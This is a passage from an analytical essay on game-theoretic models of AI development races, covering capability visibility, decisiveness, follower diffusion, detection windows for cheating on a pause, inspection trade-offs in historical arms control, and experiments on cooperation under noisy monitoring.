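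Public and private information also differ in how often they make the race dangerous. When capabilities are private, the race is dangerous only if the winner is weak, which requires its rivals to be weak too. When they are public, the race is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, however strong they are. As µ, the weight of skill relative to cutting corners, grows, the chance that two teams are both weak falls as 1/µ², while the chance that they are close falls only as 1/µ. At low µ and low enmity, however, public information can be safer. When both are 0.5, two teams run a 67 percent risk if capabilities are public and a 78 percent risk if each team knows only its own.

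A revealed ranking is more alarming when more teams compete, because the average gap between the top two falls from µ/3 with two teams to µ/6 with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry into more firms shifts its fixed pool of resources toward speed. Reducing enmity lowers the risk. With two teams and public information, halving enmity (*e*) from 0.8 to 0.4 cuts the risk from 35 to 19 percent.

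Amodei sees a gap of a few months between the American frontier companies. The model measures capability in units of the time a company could gain by dropping its precautions, so that gap could count as narrow or wide. A three-month lead is wide if skipping safety work would save a company a week, but narrow if it would save half a year.

### When luck can decide the race

In Armstrong's model, a team that is ahead by a hair wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model but let luck play a part. Two states each have a performance level *k*, which is again capability minus safety. The probability that state 1 wins is

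exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The decisiveness of the race, *m*, is how much a small performance lead raises the chance of winning. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 60 percent chance of winning when *m* is 2, 73 percent when it is 5, and 98 percent when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches the certainty in Armstrong's model. Roussel and colleagues use the same kind of contest in their moratorium model, where technological uncertainty is the inverse of decisiveness.

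When capabilities are public, this model has no simple formula for safety, but its equilibrium conditions can be solved numerically. With the enmity of 0.8 and the two gaps used above, the risks of disaster are:

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Narrow gap (0.1) | Wide gap (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 3% |
| 5 | 49% | 27% |
| 20 | 85% | 37% |
| No limit (Armstrong's case) | 88% | 25% |

Luck makes the biggest difference to close rivals. At a decisiveness of 5, a leader that is only 0.1 ahead keeps its safety at 0.54 instead of 0.125, because cutting it further would add little to its chance of winning but much to its chance of causing a disaster. At a decisiveness of 2, close rivals don't cut safety at all. Only a follower far behind does; it cuts safety slightly and sometimes wins by luck.

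Emery-Xu and colleagues analyze the same three information cases as Armstrong. When states don't know even their own capability, they both choose the same safety level, which falls as enmity and decisiveness rise. When capability is private, more capable states choose higher safety levels. When it is public, safety depends on the capability gap between the states. They prove that the no-information case is never more dangerous than the private one, but a state that already knows its own capability can hardly return to the no-information case.

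The more practical comparison is between private and public knowledge of capabilities. When capabilities become public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. In the paper's main example, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, the first effect is stronger when decisiveness is below about 6, so public knowledge is safer. Above that, the second effect is stronger and private knowledge is safer.

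The balance shifts because, in a very decisive race, a leader that can see its rival's capability gives up almost its whole advantage for safety and keeps just enough to win. In the wide-gap example, the leader gives up 0.75 of its capability for safety and the follower gives up 0.15. The difference equals the capability gap of 0.6, so their performance is level and the leader barely wins. If luck affects the outcome even a little, this certain victory becomes much closer to a toss-up. Cutting safety further then gains the leader less, so it becomes more careful, and its rival follows. When capabilities are private, the winner is usually ahead by a comfortable margin and a little luck hardly changes its chances, so safety recovers much more slowly as decisiveness falls.

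When capabilities are private, a state that knows it is weak assumes that its rival is probably stronger, and it cuts safety to compensate. Because luck affects the outcome, such a state sometimes wins. It may also be wrong about its rival, as the United States was when it built up its missile force in the late 1950s on exaggerated estimates of Soviet strength.

This is a weak argument for secrecy, even in decisive races. If decisiveness grows without limit in the main example, the risk under Armstrong's formulas is about 49 percent with both private and public information. The difference is larger when capabilities vary more, as in the earlier table, where the risks were 27 and 35 percent. Decisiveness can therefore reverse the ranking in the model, but how much secrecy would help depends on numbers that nobody has measured for AI.

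### Why the two models disagree

In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager call two of Armstrong's assumptions unrealistic, that the better performer is certain to win and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Their main model drops the first assumption but keeps the second, so only the first explains the disagreement about public information.

An extension drops the second assumption, so the loser's precautions also count toward overall safety, as they would if both states test dangerous systems along the way. This makes the race more dangerous in all three information cases, because each state bears less of the harm from its own carelessness and so takes less care. When neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9, and safety starts below its maximum, safety is 45 percent lower if the winner and loser contribute equally than if only the winner contributes.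 A wide visible gap is also less reassuring, because the follower's lapses now matter even when it loses. In the example with a decisiveness of 5 and a gap of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.84 but the follower's is only 0.44.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast how long a bomb would take. It raised spending on the bomb to 0.4 percent of its national income by 1944. It later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the United States also entered the war in December 1941, so enmity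 rose along with decisiveness and their effects can't be separated in this example.

Their examples of visibility have similar problems. South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990 without setting off a race, which they take as evidence that hiding a small gap can keep the peace. Most countries accept a large, public disadvantage under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But those countries also receive help with civilian nuclear technology and would face severe retaliation if they raced, so the visible gap may not be what restrains them.

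The hardest question is still how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is high when a technology improves on an existing one and everyone knows which steps bring progress, and low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works. In 2023 they warned against hype about language models and cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. By July 2026, the leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research. If they have also become surer of how to get there, then under the model, showing a rival that it is nearly level is more dangerous now than it was in 2023. But a field can move fast without being decisive, because two companies may both improve every month while luck still determines which of them makes the discovery that matters.

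In their summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite AI companies' behavior as evidence for low decisiveness. Leading labs regularly published their capabilities and still spent heavily on safety, which Armstrong's model does not predict for close competitors. The observation is fair, but it is weak evidence because low enmity or customer demand for reliable products would produce the same behavior. Emery-Xu and colleagues also caution against relying too much on any one model, including theirs.

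### Followers who give up

In both of these models, every competitor stays in the race and decides only how carefully to run it. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that whether a follower quits a patent race depends less on how far behind it is than on whether it can ever get ahead.

In their simplest model, two firms pay a fixed cost for research at every moment, and their chance of a discovery rises with accumulated experience. The patent is worth enough to reward one firm, but not two that both keep researching until the discovery. One firm starts earlier and both work at the same speed, so the follower can never catch up in experience, though it could still make the discovery first by luck. If both stayed in, the leader would be the first to reach the level of experience at which it is worth continuing whatever its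 rival does. From then on the leader would never leave, and the follower would lose money by staying. The follower can foresee this, so it quits at once, however small the lead.

The follower competes again if it has a chance to leapfrog the leader. Suppose the research has two stages, and a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the final one. The less experienced firm may get lucky and make the preliminary invention first, and the more experienced firm may then have to quit. Under some conditions, both firms therefore compete hard in the first stage, even though the whole race is worth winning for only one of them.

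Poor visibility can also make leapfrogging possible. In another version, firms must complete a fixed number of steps. In each period a firm can rest, take one step, or sprint two steps at more than twice the cost, and it sees what its rival did in the last period but not what it is doing now. The result depends on the gap:

- If the firms are level and not too far from the finish, both sprint.
- If one is two or more steps behind, it quits, and the leader continues at the cheaper pace.
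- If it is one step behind and the finish is near enough, both firms keep each other guessing.

Suppose the patent is worth 20, a single step costs 1, a sprint costs 3, and the leader has three steps to go. According to the paper's formulas, a follower one step behind quits 89 percent of the time and sprints otherwise. The leader sprints 57 percent of the time to guard against a sprint by the follower. If the patent is worth 40, the leader sprints 82 percent of the time.

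As the delay before each firm sees its rival's effort shrinks, the follower gives up at smaller and smaller gaps. With no delay, it quits as soon as it is behind. It quits because the leader can now see a sprint and respond in time to stay ahead, not because it has learned that it is behind, which it knew all along. This suggests that an AI leader may discourage a determined follower more by watching what the follower does than by publishing its own capability.

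*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) let effort vary more smoothly and found that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) similarly found that both firms work harder if the follower draws level. Experiments only partly support these results. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found that effort was highest among tied players, but *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind.

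Patent-race models don't include disasters, so they aren't direct evidence about safety. But in them, as in the safety models, rivals push hardest when they are close. They also suggest that a large visible lead can let the leader slow down as well, since nobody is chasing it.

### When rivals can respond, profit from second place, or learn from the leader

The competitors in Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models choose once, so none can react to what another does. If they could, a narrow gap might make cooperation easier. In the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader waits for its rival to catch up. Waiting gives up the lead, so the leader loses less by waiting when its lead is small. In one of their examples, the leader's capability is 0.1 ahead of the follower's. If the follower will cooperate once they are level, waiting is worth 0.370 to the leader under the model's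 formulas, compared with 0.345 for racing on. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting immediately is better than racing forever only when the lead is below about 0.29. If the follower would keep racing after catching up, waiting is worth only 0.340, and even a leader with a small lead should race.

A small revealed capability gap can be the most dangerous kind if rivals must commit before they see how the other behaves, but the most promising kind if each can see the other's pace and expects restraint once they are level. This is a reason to combine information about rivals' relative capabilities with evidence of how they are behaving.

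Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, show that evidence of conduct can also undermine restraint when trust is limited. Each of two firms develops at full speed until it stops for good, and each learns after a delay whether the other has stopped. If the danger is high, the firms are in a trust dilemma, and each thinks there is some chance that its rival is a type that never stops. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster news means that a firm loses little by waiting until it has seen the other stop. Because both firms can reason this way, the equilibrium in which they stop immediately disappears. If the news becomes fast enough, stopping first is safe again, because a rational rival will see it and follow almost at once.

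The patent models also make quitting easy, because a firm that leaves the race stops spending and loses only a prize it was unlikely to win. Fudenberg and colleagues note that if research were profitable for both firms, neither would leave, however far ahead the other was. AI may be closer to this situation, because a company with the second-best model can still sell it. A government that believes the winner will dominate it has an even stronger reason to stay. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity greater than 1, where a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's success. Such a follower could take more risks if it learned it was far behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players who were behind became less careful, although their carelessness endangered only themselves.

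All of these models also treat the information as given. In practice, a party chooses what to disclose, and it has reason to advertise a large lead and hide a small one. A rival that understands this may take silence as a sign that the race is close. It may also doubt a claim to a large lead, since a party that wants its rivals to give up would exaggerate its lead if it could.

Finally, the static safety models treat capability as fixed from the start, and followers in the patent models gain experience only through their own work. AI companies also learn from one another, so Gan lets part of the follower's progress come from the leader through diffusion. A leader that demonstrates its capability to show that it is too far ahead to catch can then also show the follower what is possible and where to look for it.

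## Theory: how fast cheating must be found and what inspection gives away

Diffusion speeds up a follower but also makes it dependent on the leader. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy. Gan uses this effect to calculate how long a country could pause before a rival overtook it, and from that, how quickly cheating on an agreement to pause would have to be detected.

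### How long a halted leader stays ahead

In the model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, *a*, each month. Diffusion also closes a fixed share, δ, of the follower's gap with the leader each month, because there is more to copy from a leader that is further ahead. When the gap is *G*, the follower's speed is therefore *a* + δ*G*.

Suppose the leader halts when the gap is *G*₀. The gap shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly, and it reaches zero after

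*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ months, where *u* = δ*G*₀/*a*.

The ratio *u* is the follower's rate of progress from diffusion divided by its rate of progress from its own research, at the moment of the halt.

A six-month lead means that the follower would need six months to close the gap at its current speed, so the lead is *G*₀/(*a* + δ*G*₀). A follower that relies entirely on its own research maintains its speed after the halt and catches up in six months. One that relies on diffusion slows down as the gap narrows, so it takes longer. The ratio of catch-up time to lead is (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*, which is always greater than 1 and grows with *u*.

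Gan assumes a lead of about six months that takes 12 months to close. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development. The ratio is then 2, which requires a *u* of about 3.9, so diffusion must supply about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress. The follower makes up 4.1 of the six months in the first half year after the halt and needs another half year for the remaining 1.9. The 80 percent is inferred from the assumed 12 months, and nobody has measured it. If the lead were eight months, the same catch-up time would imply 58 percent.

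The formula also applies to short pauses. A company three months behind Anthropic, with the same mix of research and diffusion, would close about 1.2 months of the gap during a six-week pause, compared with 1.5 months if it advanced by research alone.

A leader can also slow down without halting. If it advances at speed ν, the gap settles at (ν − *a*)/δ, where the leader adds to the gap as fast as the follower closes it. If ν is at least *a*, the follower never overtakes, because a follower that is almost level has almost nothing left to copy. If ν is below *a*, the follower eventually passes the leader unless the leader finishes first. This threshold is about a fifth of the leader's original speed in the example, and about 13 percent in Gan's fuller version, where better models speed up research. Because research speed in the fuller version grows only with the square root of compute, the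 leader could stay ahead by spending less than 1 percent of its compute on capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed.

But a leader that merely stays ahead has less time to react later. In the example, if it moves at half speed, its lead shrinks toward 2.2 months of progress. If it then stopped, the follower would catch up in under seven months instead of 12.

### Slowing down while a rival races

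A country that slows down alone can make the world less safe. In Gan's scenario, AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field within 18 months at full speed. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance that the leader's own systems cause a catastrophe on the way. A government might try to lower that chance by capping the monthly risk and making companies slow down just enough to stay below the cap, or by making them do their research with models that are some months old. If one ignores the follower, the cap lowers the risk to 65 percent and the older models lower it to 68 percent. But if the follower is racing six months behind, both rules raise the risk for the world as a whole.

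| What the leader does | Catastrophe risk if the first to finish ends the danger from both | Catastrophe risk if both programs run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Caps monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Does research with older models | 87% | 97% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Pauses alone for 12 months and continues safety research | 29% | 94% |
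| Pauses jointly with the follower for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The cap and the older models slow the leader mainly near the end, when its systems are most capable and each month carries the most risk. The follower then has time to nearly catch up, so two countries run extremely dangerous systems at once, and the follower knows less about how to make its systems safe. Spreading the delay over the whole period avoids much of this.

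A joint pause of 12 months leaves a risk of 27 percent, and a pause of the same length helps a lone leader almost as much. But a lone leader cannot pause for longer than 12 months without losing its lead, while two countries that pause together can continue. As the last column shows, all of these low risks depend on the assumption that whoever finishes first can end the danger from the other's program, for example by intervening to stop it.

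### How much monitoring deters a secret advance

In a joint pause, each country must worry that the other will secretly resume. The response window is the time a restrained party has to respond to a secret advance before it is too late. Gan assumes it is too late for the leader once the follower has caught up, so the window is the follower's catch-up time minus any months the leader needs to restart its own program. The detection lag, the time between a secret advance and its discovery, must fit within this window. The repeated game discussed earlier gave a fixed limit for that lag. Here detection is a matter of chance, and improving that chance requires giving up more.

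The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma table. If monitoring produces *m* findings per month on average while a country is cheating, it exposes the cheater within a window of *w* months with probability 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). The other country then restarts, both race, and the cheater gets 1.0, whereas an undetected cheater gets 3.2. Honesty yields 2.5, so a cheater loses 1.5 if caught and gains 0.7 if not. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32 percent. With a window of 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.383/12, or about 0.032, which is one finding every 31 months.

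This much monitoring seems modest, and it deters only a rival that calculates correctly. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring.

The second bound is how much the two countries will give up to detect cheating. Gan subtracts 27*m* from each country's payoff. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At the start, deterrence takes 0.86 from each country's payoff and leaves 1.64, still more than the 1.0 from racing. At the highest *m* they would accept, the chance of discovery within 12 months is 49 percent, far below the stricter standard of 90 percent.

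The two bounds meet when 0.383/*w* equals 0.056, at a window of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the inspection needed to deter cheating gives away more than the agreement is worth.

### Why the time runs out

During the pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and research speed every 12. A secret program that starts two years into the pause therefore does research four times as fast as one that starts on the first day. It needs less than half as long to reach the leader's frozen capability level, but more than a quarter as long, because diffusion doesn't speed up with compute. The capability gap stays the same throughout the pause, so anyone who watches only the gap will miss this change.

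| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Payoff from restraint after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The window for finding cheating falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8, when the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't start at all. Slow decisions also shorten the agreement, which ends at month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart. Inspectors who need up to ten months to find cheating would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

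The countries can also make the agreement last longer by making restraint more valuable. If the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this, the pause becomes safer for both. In the example, this raises the payoff of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6 and extends the agreement to month 25.5.

Similar rivals have less time to detect cheating because a follower's own research, unlike diffusion, doesn't fade as the gap closes, and it grows with compute. If diffusion supplies 41 percent rather than 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, the window at the start is 7.6 months and the agreement ends at month 2.5. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind can catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring this follower from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and the two rivals would agree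 to that much only if monitoring were cheaper.

American AI companies are only a few months apart, so they are closer to this case than to the main example. For a rival with equal compute that is three months behind, Gan's formula gives a window of about 2.6 months. Fudenberg and Koh found that a leader loses little by waiting when its lead is small. But a small lead also makes cheating hard to respond to, so close rivals can gain from mutual restraint only if they would learn of cheating very quickly.

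These dates depend on illustrative values for the payoffs, the price of monitoring and the catch-up time, so they are not forecasts. The result is also sensitive to how dangerous a race would be. The payoff table puts the risk from a race at 40 percent, but Gan's scenario puts it at 80 percent. With the scenario's risks, the leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, avoiding it is worth so little that the agreement lasts only a few days.

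The calculation also treats being overtaken, even temporarily, as a decisive loss. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day and meets no response passes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the final level first. This follower has little to gain by cheating if only finishing first matters, but the window matters as much as the model assumes if a temporary lead is enough to disable a rival's program.

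As in the repeated game, mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when monitoring is both good enough and cheap enough.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this expense is usually trivial compared with the cost of arming. A state can prove that it is keeping an agreement by giving inspectors enough access, but it often refuses because of the transparency-security trade-off: inspection detailed enough to prove compliance may also expose what the state needs to keep secret.

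In their model, one state may arm and a rival watches it. The watched state can admit inspectors or stay closed, which leaves the rival with only spies and satellites. If the watched state agrees not to arm, the rival offers it better terms in their disputes. Both can gain by avoiding the cost of arming and any conflict that would follow.

Such a deal needs enough openness to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the deal and exploit the weaknesses it has found. These two conditions set a minimum and a maximum level of openness. If intelligence agencies can reach the minimum on their own, the deal needs no inspectors. Otherwise, it is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

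The prisoner's dilemma payoffs can illustrate this. Suppose the leader inspects the follower, which will comply if the chance of detection, *q*, is at least 32 percent. The leader also learns more from more thorough inspection, which raises its racing payoff from 1.0 to 1.0 + *Lq*, where *L* measures how much the information helps it race. For simplicity, the follower's payoffs stay the same. The leader keeps the deal as long as racing pays no more than 2.5. If *L* is 3, the leader keeps the deal up to a *q* of 50 percent, so any *q* between 32 and 50 percent works. If *L* is 5, the leader breaks the deal once *q* is above 30 percent, so no level of inspection keeps both sides in the deal.

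In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, no matter how tempting cheating was or how slowly the victim could respond. Inspectors could then watch everything, so a cheater would do no better than a state that armed openly without a deal. Both sides would also save money by not arming.

The faster a state can arm, the more closely its rival has to watch it. Together, the two models imply that as compute grows during a pause and the response window shrinks, the minimum level of openness needed rises but the safe level does not. A pause could therefore become unworkable after a year or two, even if monitoring were free.

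### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence could not confirm the suspension from outside the country. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear program before the war and most of its biological program for years afterward, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

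Inspectors therefore needed access to the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the programs. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to such sites. Many American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

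Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, inspections would have reassured the United States and prevented the war. The evidence that Saddam feared the inspectors is strong, but it is less certain that the United States, after years of trying to remove him, would have left him in power once it knew he was disarmed. Still, a state that refuses inspectors may be hiding something other than cheating, and its rival can easily mistake the refusal for a sign of cheating.

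Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report any serious violation in time. The naval treaties of Washington and London needed no inspectors and held until the mid-1930s. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Armies were also harder to limit because conscripts could quickly return to service. The Allies had managed to police such limits in defeated Germany, but only with intrusive supervision.

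Britain refused to accept similar inspections. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the Admiralty wrote that this was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain had also promised to defend France against Germany, and inspectors might have shown the French how little the promise was worth. The United States feared that Japan would learn how poorly defended the Philippines were. Both governments were hiding weaknesses, which gave them a reason to refuse inspection even if they did not plan to cheat.

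As early as 1951, the CIA noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also disclose more American secrets. In 1964, talks on freezing the number of strategic missiles failed. A few years later, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced an agreement without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to better satellites. It probably also helped that the Soviet Union was by then putting its military missiles into hardened silos while still launching its space rockets from open pads, which made the two easier to tell apart.

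Satellites could not reliably follow intermediate-range missiles, which were smaller and moved on trucks. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anytime, anywhere. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories either. In the second round of talks, the United States proposed close inspection of a single missile plant, using a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were mostly using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds, so a broader change in Soviet policy may explain part of the success. But the sensor also helped, because it provided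 evidence of compliance while revealing almost nothing else.

The arms races in these three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This indicates how much was at stake, but not how much of the spending better inspection would have prevented. Coe and Vaynman also suggest that a third party could inspect and report only whether a state complied. Each side would have to trust it to report violations and keep out the other's spies, and Iraq had good reason to doubt that a third party would keep spies out.

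### Whether AI escapes the trade-off

Most military technology has civilian counterparts, which makes some weapons much harder to limit than others. *The Manhattan Trap* applies two tests to such technology. If outsiders can't easily tell military from civilian use, inspectors have to look more closely. If armed forces and businesses use the technology everywhere, close inspection will also reveal a lot of other information. The record of arms control broadly fits this pattern.

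| | Used for few purposes | Used for many purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognize | Long-range missiles since about 1970: limits, at first without inspectors | Warships: limits that rivals could check through their own intelligence |
| Military use is hard to recognize | Nuclear fuel: limits with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons since the 1970s, drones and cyber weapons: no agreed limits |

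A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to check. Most countries let them, because a visit reveals little else about their armed forces. Anti-satellite weapons have been much harder to control. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and by the 1980s American forces and businesses relied on satellites for many other purposes. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit these weapons.

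AI in general falls into the same category as satellites, and *The Manhattan Trap* concedes that controlling all of it is unlikely to succeed. But it argues that a project to build superintelligence would be different, because it would need the largest data centers and recognizable AI chips, which would set it apart from ordinary commercial AI. Satellites could already see its construction, so monitoring that would reveal nothing new. And since nobody has superintelligence yet, no army or economy depends on it. States could protect their other secrets by keeping the clusters that train the most advanced models away from the computers that run military AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly recommends building AI data centers apart from other data centers and sensitive military sites, to reduce the loss of privacy from close monitoring.

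Separation would help in a case like Iraq's, where the inspectors' target and the state's other secrets were in the same building. It does less to protect the secrets of AI development. Satellite images can show a data center but not what its chips are doing. In the pause that Gan models, companies continue to serve customers and do safety research, and both use the same kind of chips as forbidden capability research. To tell the permitted work from the forbidden work, inspectors may need evidence about the models, data and code, which are what a competitor would most like to have.

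In the military cases, leaked information mainly helped a rival attack a state or judge its strength. In AI, it could also help the rival catch up. By Gan's formula, if inspections raised the rate of diffusion by 10 percent, the follower's catch-up time in the constant-speed example would fall from 12 months to about 11.4. If the leak were large, the leader could lose more time than it gained from earlier detection.

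Size may also become a less reliable sign of a forbidden project. *The Manhattan Trap* acknowledges that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or train with much less compute. Anthropic has said that outsiders tended to overestimate the compute behind its 2026 models, which suggests that outsiders already find it hard to infer a project's scale.

The best solution would be an AI equivalent of the missile sensor, which confirms compliance and reveals little else. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think that states could eventually build one from several overlapping methods. But they expect that cheaters could get around the methods that rely on chips or attached devices until research advances substantially. Interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence work need less preparation, though nobody knows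 how reliably they would expose a government determined to cheat.

Whether imperfect checks are enough depends on what the rivals want. They are enough in the trust dilemma that *The Manhattan Trap* assumes, but a state with prisoner's dilemma payoffs will cheat whenever it expects to get away with it often enough. Against a close rival of that kind, inspectors may have only a few months to find evidence of cheating, and they would need access to the secrets that rival has most reason to protect.

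## Experiments on visible moves and visible standings

The models discussed so far assume that rivals calculate correctly. Economists have tested how people respond to what they see by paying volunteers, mostly students, to play prisoner's dilemmas and contests. Some experiments vary how well players can see each other's moves, which corresponds to evidence about conduct, and others vary whether players can see who is ahead, which corresponds to evidence about position.

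### How soon a cheater meets a response

In the models, restraint survives only if a cheater cannot profit for long before the other side responds. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested this with anonymous pairs who played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds at a time. Earnings built up continuously, and each player could see the other's choice and change their own at any moment, so a cheater could profit only for an instant before the other responded. In most versions of this game, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 percent. The rate was less than half as high when the game had eight rounds, which let a cheater profit for an eighth of it, and close to zero when players chose only once and a cheater could profit for the whole game.

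This supports the emphasis on the response window, but these players saw every move perfectly. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, varied how long players in a simulated market had to wait before changing their output, and showed them only a noisy price. The advantage of a quick response disappeared. Theory suggests this is because a player who can react at once may punish after too few observations, while one who has to wait sees more evidence first. A company that could restart a paused training run within days would deter cheating well if it had good evidence, but if it had only rumors, it might end the pause by mistake.

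### How clear the evidence is

*Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) is the most direct test of noisy evidence. In the experiment, 240 students at Ohio State University played a game modeled on two firms that can each restrict output or flood the market. If both restricted output, each earned 25 points per round, and if neither did, each earned 16. If only one did, that player earned 15 and the other earned 28. After every round the game had a 10 percent chance of ending, and when it ended, the players started again with new partners.

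In the noisy versions, players couldn't see each other's choices, only a shared number that varied randomly around 20 if both cooperated, 18 if one cheated and 16 if both cheated. This random variation had no effect on earnings, so any change in behavior came from the quality of the information. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the players achieved after some practice, where 0 is what they would earn if both always cheated and 1 is what they would earn if both always cooperated.

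| What players saw after each round | Standard deviation of the error | Most that theory allows | What players achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other's move | None | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| A number with low noise | 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| A number with medium noise | 5.7 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| A number with high noise | 14.1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Nothing | – | 0 | 0.27 |
| The move of a partner they had for one round only | None | 0 | 0.42 |

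Clearer evidence led to more cooperation at every step, as Kandori's theorem suggests. But as the evidence became noisier, cooperation declined much more gradually than the theory predicts. With medium noise, the typical error was almost three times the two-point drop that a single cheater caused, yet the players still achieved 70 percent of the possible gain. With high noise, they did about as well as strangers who met only once. Players who received no information at all did worst, although in theory they should have done no worse than the strangers.

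Most players used the evidence in a simple way. In all but one version, the rule that best fit their behavior was to cooperate if the latest number was above some threshold and cheat if it was below. Players who could see moves exactly were less severe than the grim trigger rule. They cooperated 94 percent of the time after a round of mutual cooperation, and still cooperated 43 percent of the time after a round in which they had cooperated and the other player had cheated.

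### Giving a rival the benefit of the doubt

A rival can also break an agreement by accident, for instance if a subsidiary starts a project that its government had promised to stop. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied this with 384 volunteers at a Harvard laboratory. In most sessions, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players knew the odds and learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's, so an apparent betrayal could be an accident. The games lasted about eight rounds on average.

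The experiments also varied the temptation to cheat, shown in the table as the gain from cheating a cooperative partner once, divided by each player's gain per round from mutual cooperation. In Gan's prisoner's dilemma, it is 0.7/1.5, or 47 percent. The table's last column shows how often players who had been cooperating kept cooperating right after their partner's first defection.

| Temptation | Reversed moves | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperation after a first defection |
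|---|---|---|---|
| 200% | 1 in 8 | 32% | Under 30% |
| 100% | 1 in 8 | 49% | 63% |
| 67% | 1 in 8 | 61% | 67% |
| 33% | 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% |
| 33% | 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% |
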